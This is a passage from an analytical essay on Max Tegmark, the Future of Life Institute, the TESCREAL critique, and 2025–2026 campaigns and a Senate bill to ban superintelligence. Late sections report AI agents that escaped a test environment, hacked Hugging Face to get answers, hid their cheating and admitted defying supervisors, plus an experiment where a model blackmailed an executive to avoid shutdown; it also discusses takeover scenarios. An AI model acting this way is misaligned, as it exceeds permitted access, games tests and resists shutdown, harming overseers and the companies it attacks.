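Gebru and Torres argue more convincingly from the attitudes they find among the movements' current members, such as a preoccupation with IQ and approving references to Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres regard as a scientific racist. Bostrom once listed "dysgenic pressures", meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, as an existential risk. In January 2023 he apologised for racist posts from the 1990s and said that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". These examples concern Bostrom and other writers, not Tegmark, and the fear that AI will kill everyone does not depend on any view about who should have children.

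### Tegmark's book and FLI's money

Critics seeking to connect Tegmark himself to TESCREAL ideas can find material in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The title refers to life that can redesign both its body and its mind. In a chapter on the next billion years and beyond, Tegmark works out how much energy a civilisation could draw from stars and black holes and how far it could spread through the universe. He uses Bostrom's phrase "cosmic endowment" for all that life could make use of, and writes that without advanced technology, life will have been a brief flash in an almost endless, meaningless cosmos.

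This is close to the utopia that Torres describes in a passage quoted by Mindplex, where people become immortal, colonise the universe and number in the trillions. It also puts Tegmark nearer to TESCREAL ideas than FLI tends to admit. But he sets out about a dozen possible futures in the book, some of them dreadful, and asks readers which they would want. The longtermism that worries Torres is also the view that a vast future outweighs the people alive now, and someone can be excited about such a future without holding that view.

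The sociological claim has more support. The EA Forum lists FLI's founders as Tegmark, Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Krakovna later researched AI safety at DeepMind. Tallinn, who made his money from Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind, and according to Fortune (2020) that experience first made him afraid of superhuman AI. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023). Musk paid for FLI's first grant programme, co-founded OpenAI, and registered another AI company, xAI, in the month he signed the pause letter.

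Torres told Popular Science, in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that longtermists had promoted AGI as a saviour, billionaires had believed them and started companies, and now the longtermists were "freaking out" at the speed of progress. This account has some basis, since Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community and is now among the most pessimistic people in the field, with helping to get OpenAI funded. *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, by the philosopher Alice Crary (2026), also traces longtermism to Yudkowsky's circle in California in the early 2000s, before Oxford philosophers named effective altruism in 2011.

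Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI $665.8 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. Critics emphasize Musk's funding, but the Musk Foundation's gift that year was less than 1% of Buterin's. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, has given $1.9 million. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* shows that Gebru and Torres list Buterin and Tallinn under rationalism, so by their classification most of FLI's money still comes from within the TESCREAL bundle.

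The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that Buterin's gift came without conditions and created an endowment that guarantees FLI's independence. It also says that FLI takes no money from AI companies and that Tallinn, who has been on the board from the start, is the only donor with a say in its decisions. That is a large exception, since he has invested in two of the companies that FLI wants to restrain. He may have invested to influence them, or because he thought others would build AGI anyway. Either way, Gebru and Torres are right that some of the same people have funded both the race and the warnings about it, though this doesn't show that the warnings serve the race.

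### FLI's denial and Brennan's reply

FLI faced the charge of longtermism within days of the pause letter. Mark Brakel, its director of policy, replied to Bender on Twitter that FLI was not longtermist. Bender challenged him to reveal FLI's funders and to stop publishing letters "dripping with xrisk-style AI hype". The political scientist Josh Gellers (2023), who described the exchange in *Open Letter, Closed Minds*, called the charge an ad hominem attack. He questioned the ethicists' motives in turn, suspecting that they simply wanted the credit.

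Gellers is right that a funder's philosophy cannot make a claim about AI false. Bender's question was still fair to ask of a group seeking to change the law, and FLI now answers much of it on its website. FLI's statement that it is "not affiliated" with effective altruism or longtermism is less convincing, because an organisation can share a view without belonging to a movement. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel over the letter as the start of an "identity-based conflict" between people worried about existing harms and people worried about future ones, and both sides of this exchange were certainly arguing about who belonged to which group.

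Tegmark does not appear to have answered the TESCREAL paper directly. The closest thing to a reply is his earlier TIME essay, in which he wrote about extinction in the coming decades, which would kill people alive today.

The fullest reply was Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan points out that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to wipe us out, while Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions outsiders may miss, for example that the future will soon become very strange and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in voting. Anyone explaining their disputes to a medieval peasant would need a term like "liberal democracy". But Brennan says Torres treats people who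 accept one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all, even though many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

Torres had already acknowledged that accelerationists and doomers differ on the odds of catastrophe. Although the two sides share a vision of the cosmos, this difference leads doomers to ask for a ban and accelerationists to ask for speed. Gebru has also applied the TESCREAL label very freely. In May 2023 she wrote that Bengio had "decided to FULLY align himself" with the bundle by writing about rogue AI and citing people like Bostrom, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). If people can earn the label just by taking the risk seriously, it isn't a reason to dismiss their concern.

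Brennan concludes that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is correct for a danger that is near and fairly likely.

### Counting only people alive now

Torres's moral objection is that people who expect almost infinite value in the future and think the ends justify the means can excuse nearly anything in the present. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) similarly warns that a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice people's well-being today to prevent a prophesied extinction. Yudkowsky gave these critics an example when someone asked him how many people could die to stop a superintelligence. He replied that there need only be enough survivors "to form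 a viable reproductive population", since humanity might then still reach the stars. He later deleted the post.

Tegmark's case does not need longtermist reasoning. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, without counting any future people. That is more than the number of people who die each year from all causes. A government that believed this estimate would have ample reason to act for the sake of its present citizens.

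Counting future people changes how much sacrifice is justified when the chance of extinction is tiny. A one-in-a-billion chance means eight expected deaths among people alive now, which would justify very little. If the future could hold a thousand trillion people, the same chance would mean a million expected lives lost, and a longtermist might demand large sacrifices to avoid it. Tegmark has not relied on such small odds. The survey he cites concerned a chance of 10% or more.

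Longtermism also affects how long a ban people can justify. On the same generous assumption as before, that advanced AI would one day prevent every death, someone who counts only present lives should accept at most 16 months of delay to eliminate a 1% risk, while a longtermist could accept centuries. Tegmark thinks the risk is far higher than 1%, which would justify a longer delay, but a permanent ban is harder to defend without counting future generations than a six-month pause was.

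The best objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows where the 1% comes from. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. They point out that a coin's odds come from repeated trials, whereas surveys about AGI collect personal judgements about something without precedent. They cite Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that extinction from AI has no "reference class", meaning a set of similar past cases to count.

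This makes it hard to say how much anyone should give up. If the true figure is 0.1%, the 16 months shrink to about seven weeks. But the risk may not be small, and governments often have to act on judgement alone.

### How the charge fits a campaign for prohibition

Gebru and Torres argue that talk of safety lets companies pose as guardians of humanity while they build dangerous products, and that the movement sees AGI as its way to paradise. FLI's October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence fits poorly with this argument, because Tegmark was asking companies to stop building the technology that the movement supposedly expected to bring paradise.

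Tegmark's support for a ban does not prove that he isn't a longtermist, since a longtermist can easily support one. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. But Tegmark's support for a ban counts against the idea that his campaign makes the AI race look morally justified. It also brings his position close to that of Torres, who, as Brennan notes, supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent.

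Torres draws a more useful distinction in *Human Extinction* (2023), between a future in which our species dies out and leaves no successors and one in which something else takes our place. By 2025 they were writing about "pro-extinctionists" in Silicon Valley, who would welcome our replacement by digital minds. Tegmark recounts an argument over such a view in *Life 3.0*, in which Google co-founder Larry Page defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of being "speciesist". Tegmark now campaigns to keep humans in control, and FLI describes its mission as advocating "for a human future". Torres's distinction therefore separates Tegmark from Page, whereas the TESCREAL label groups them together.

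By 2025, a civil-society group could use part of the critique without the acronym TESCREAL or the history of eugenics, as Loi and colleagues show. They name FLI among the influential organisations in AI policy. They say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, and they accept that future people matter, but they reject multiplying small probabilities by enormous populations until no present concern can compete. They hold that people's rights are not quantities that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

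Some of their complaints do not apply to Tegmark. They accuse AGI's proponents of treating superintelligence as destiny instead of "one policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided", but a prohibition is an attempt to avoid it. They also say that longtermists concentrate on risks that do not threaten companies' business models, but a ban on superintelligence would threaten the several companies that are trying to build it.

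Their argument about institutions is harder for FLI to dismiss. They write that human rights violations can weaken democracy, and that weak democracies may fail to cooperate against existential threats. They argue that longtermists give this risk much less attention than misaligned AI, though they admit that this bias needs empirical study. But a prohibition on superintelligence would depend on governments that can cooperate and enforce the law, so FLI has its own reasons to care about the damage AI is doing to them now.

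## The campaign to prohibit superintelligence and its critics, October 2025 to December 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute replaced its call for a pause with the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". A short preamble lists concerns that range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction.

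The statement came out on 22 October, and some headlines featured its least likely signatories, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Bengio, Hinton, Russell and five Nobel laureates signed. So did Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser; the retired admiral Mike Mullen; evangelical leaders; and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the pause letter, including 5,000 from the same petition on the campaign group Ekō's site.

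FLI released a poll on the same day. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and he has repeated the claim since. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people with no opinion, rather than only the 64% who supported his proposal.

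### FLI's answer on present harms

The ethicists' complaint about distraction returned within weeks. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, wrote that debates about a future AGI draw attention away from Amazon warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. He also noted that Biden's executive order, which Buolamwini had praised for its breadth, mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strictest requirements on developers of the largest models. That is a fair qualification to the evidence from 2023. However, he mainly criticises people who warn about superintelligence while building it, and FLI wants to stop them from building it.

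The Future of Life Institute gave its fullest answer in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The prohibition on superintelligence is one of its 33 principles. Others would require companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and would bar them from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots. People could have their personal data deleted from training sets. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties over banned products aimed at children. By December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed.

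FLI has also done some practical work on companion chatbots. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from companion apps. FLI also announced an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

This goes a long way towards the accountability and transparency that "Stochastic Parrots" called for. But the declaration does not mention discrimination, the unpaid use of artists' work, or the people who label data and moderate content for low wages. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supported the declaration's spirit through its technology institute and published a supplement that adds collective bargaining, copyright and civil rights. FLI may have chosen harms that Bannon and Rice could both endorse, such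 as those to children and families. That is sensible coalition-building, but it leaves out discrimination, the subject with which much of AI ethics began.

### Dean Ball's case against a ban

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive as soon as it appeared. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, pointed out that Krishnan does not expect even AGI soon. If Krishnan is right, a ban on superintelligence would stop very little for years.

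Ball and Tegmark debated the statement in November in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by Shapira. Ball argued that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and that any definition would also cover systems people want. He imagined a "GPT-7" that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up several sciences, including AI research, and is better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think it would necessarily be dangerous. FLI's inconsistent wording slightly supports his point about definitions, since the threshold is "essentially all" cognitive tasks in the statement but "most" in Hardin's press release.

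Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence and could instead list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the US government. Before releasing a system, a company would have to convince an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US drug regulator, that the system was very unlikely to cause those harms. Independent experts with no financial stake would judge the evidence.

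Ball doubted that this would work for a general-purpose system. Aviation regulators check claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody has an equivalent list of claims to check for a model that can do almost anything. He also remarked, correctly, that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. A licensing system amounts to a prohibition if no company can make its case, but the statement also called for public buy-in, which the FDA does not require to approve a drug.

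Tegmark said the vagueness was deliberate. He argued that people demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had settled what counted as a child or as labour, and that experts worked out the details once the political will existed. This is a good defence of a petition, though it would not excuse a vague bill.

Enforcement is a harder problem. Ball argued that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. A ban that ends when scientists agree it is safe must therefore let somebody do the research, and that group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". He said he would have kept quiet about a permanent ban. Tegmark came closest to answering this when he compared AI with biology, where researchers need prior approval and special facilities for dangerous work. The comparison suggests several licensed laboratories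 instead of one, but leaves open how close they could come to building a superintelligence.

Ball fears tyranny more than he fears losing a race to China. He thinks a licensing agency would let established interests block technology that threatened them. He imagined a panel, including union representatives, that would unanimously find that GPT-7 was not plotting to take over the world and then reject it because it might eliminate jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and said he would be happy to start with a single rule requiring a company to make a good quantitative case that its system won't overthrow the government. Such a narrow rule would give officials much less power to abuse. But Tegmark has said that many people signed the statement because of concerns about jobs or for religious reasons, and they may want more than this rule.

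Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if nobody regulates the companies. Ball trusted developers not to release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had not known what it would do either. He wrongly claimed that it had maimed more than 100,000 American babies. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, because the FDA refused to approve it. That refusal supports Tegmark's case for regulation better than the figure he gave.

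### Senator Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a 75-minute public discussion at the Capitol about the existential threat of AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), his guests were Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and, by video from China, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Tegmark said the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI was probably "a lot higher than 20%".

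Supporters of fast development objected to the Chinese guests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Domino Theory reported. Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning", according to The Daily Wire. Nathan Leamer, who runs the group Build American AI, called the event an "anti innovation party" with guests from "CCP-controlled organizations". The newsletter NonZero traced his group's backing to Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million.

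Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Within two weeks he welcomed news that the two governments planned to discuss AI risks themselves, in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. After that, it was difficult to argue that talking to Chinese experts was wrong in itself. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made a more careful objection in comments to Fox News (2026). He respected Sanders's concerns and wanted questions asked about child safety and lost jobs, but without the Chinese Communist Party as a partner.

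Tegmark thinks the China argument is mostly an excuse. He told NonZero that American companies have found that the easiest way to avoid regulation is to say "But China!" At the panel he described meeting Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and said it made no sense to "legalize this kind of evil for profit because China". He is surely right about chatbots for teenagers, since the United States would lose no strategic advantage by protecting them, but the same reasoning does not extend to the most capable systems.

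For those, Tegmark relies on an argument from the Ball debate. He distinguishes a race for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with controllable tools, from a "suicide race" to release a superintelligence first. He is confident that China's leaders, who prize control, would not let a company build something that could overthrow them. His evidence was a story from Musk, who said that he warned Chinese officials of this in 2023 and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. But China had been regulating recommendation algorithms since 2022. The motive is plausible, but a government that wants control can still misjudge whether it can control a particular system.

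Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, attacked the same event from the other side. They played clips of it on their podcast with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology-policy researcher. In one clip, Tegmark told people to go to the Washington zoo and ask whether the smartest species was in the cages, and said he had done "this experiment" with his three-year-old son. Maréchal objected, "That is not an experiment!" She is right, though Tegmark can hardly have meant it literally. Hanna criticized the analogy itself, saying that cages reflect what humans want to do to animals, not a law that more intelligent species dominate less intelligent ones. Bender added that viruses and bacteria can "take us out" too. Her example weakens the idea that the smartest species always wins, but it also supports Tegmark's old point about the heat-seeking missile.

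Maréchal's main charge was that Sanders and the whole panel gave all the agency to an imaginary machine and excused the people who build it and profit from it. She said that people who discuss nuclear weapons, by contrast, know that humans decide what happens to the bombs. The charge is unfair to Sanders, who had opened by accusing "the richest, most powerful people in the world" of building a runaway train with no brakes. FLI's declaration also says that AI must not become a "liability shield" for those who deploy it.

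Tegmark promises that we can have excellent AI tools without superintelligence. Hanna argued that if the companies accepted that bargain, they would still have enormous economic and political power. The declaration opposes AI monopolies in a single sentence and does not say what to do about companies that are already dominant.

Tegmark was delighted by the breadth of his support. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that he called it the "Bernie to Bannon coalition". He appeared on Bannon's podcast on the day of the panel. When a journalist asked what Bannon had in common with Rice and the faith leaders, Tegmark answered, "They're all human." He considers a shared danger reason enough to work together. Maréchal was scathing about progressives who join forces with effective altruists because both dislike the technology industry's right wing.

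### Is superintelligence invented?

On the podcast, Maréchal said a takeover by superintelligence was "made up", and Bender said superintelligence would never happen. When Krueger said the leading companies used AI to write almost all their code, Hanna called the claim "bullshit" and asked for evidence. She also distrusted benchmark scores, because good results on narrow tests may not carry over to real work. Bender suspected that the answers were in the models' training data.

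It was reasonable to ask for evidence in May, but by the end of the year there was plenty. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Also in October, Retraction Watch reported, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them because of a sign error. In May, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. The model could not have memorised the solution, because nobody had solved the problem before. Bender's phrase for these systems, "synthetic text extruding machines", is no longer a very useful description of what they can do.

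New evidence about control also emerged in July, when the public learned that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

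At the panel, Tegmark had described an Anthropic experiment in which a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down, and Bender had dismissed it as "interactive fiction". That was fair, because Anthropic had invented the executive, but the same objection does not apply to the Hugging Face case, which involved a real company. The two-week delay also counts against Ball's belief that developers would recognise a dangerous system in time.

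The capabilities have proved to be more than hype, but that does not show that AI will kill everyone. The agents were trying to pass a test, and people eventually caught them. To cause extinction, a system would have to withstand efforts to stop it by people who knew about it, and no system in 2026 came close to that. The mathematical results also lend Ball some support, because some of the abilities he described for GPT-7 arrived years early, and proving theorems did not make AI a threat to anyone.

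The complaint about hype still holds if hype means talk that sells a product, whether or not the talk is true. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

### The Sanders bill and the "new species"

Sanders wrote the bill with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported its unveiling on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

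Ball's worry about definitions turned out to be well founded. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. FLI's statement concerns AI that significantly outperforms everyone at essentially everything. The bill's threshold is lower, so a court could plausibly find that models on sale in 2026 already meet it. A second clause, much closer to what Tegmark fears, covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

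The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) replied that the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the most dire risks "remain speculative", and that China would not stop just because the United States did. Extinction is still a speculative risk, but loss of control no longer is. China's refusal to stop would be the bill's main weakness unless the international agreements materialise.

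The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to get far in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, but Trump can still veto a bill, and Democrats are divided. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had called Sanders's earlier proposal for a moratorium on new AI data centres "idiocy".

A week before the unveiling, Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). He held it with Tegmark, Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards Tegmark said concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington and again asked for an "FDA for AI", according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). Such an agency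 would approve products case by case, which is a much milder measure than a permanent ban.

In October Tegmark told the science communicator Brian Keating that we should think of superintelligent AI as a new species. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) summarises his reasoning. He defined a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and said AI can already copy itself. He said robots that outperformed us could build factories and make more robots. If they wanted to cover California with data centres and people defended their homes, the robots might treat the people as an obstacle, as we treat ants, without having set out to kill anyone.

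A computer worm is also a species by that definition, so the label adds little to the argument. It also leaves Tegmark open to the complaint Bender and Hanna made in May, when they mocked Sanders and Krueger for talking about AI as a rival species. The risk in the California example comes from conflicting goals and unequal power, which Tegmark can describe without biology. InternetUA reports only a general reply from unnamed critics, who say corporations use apocalyptic talk to lobby for rules against cheaper open models. That reply repeats the 2023 charge of regulatory capture and does not answer Tegmark's question to Keating's audience about how people would keep control of billions of machines that think better and faster than they do.
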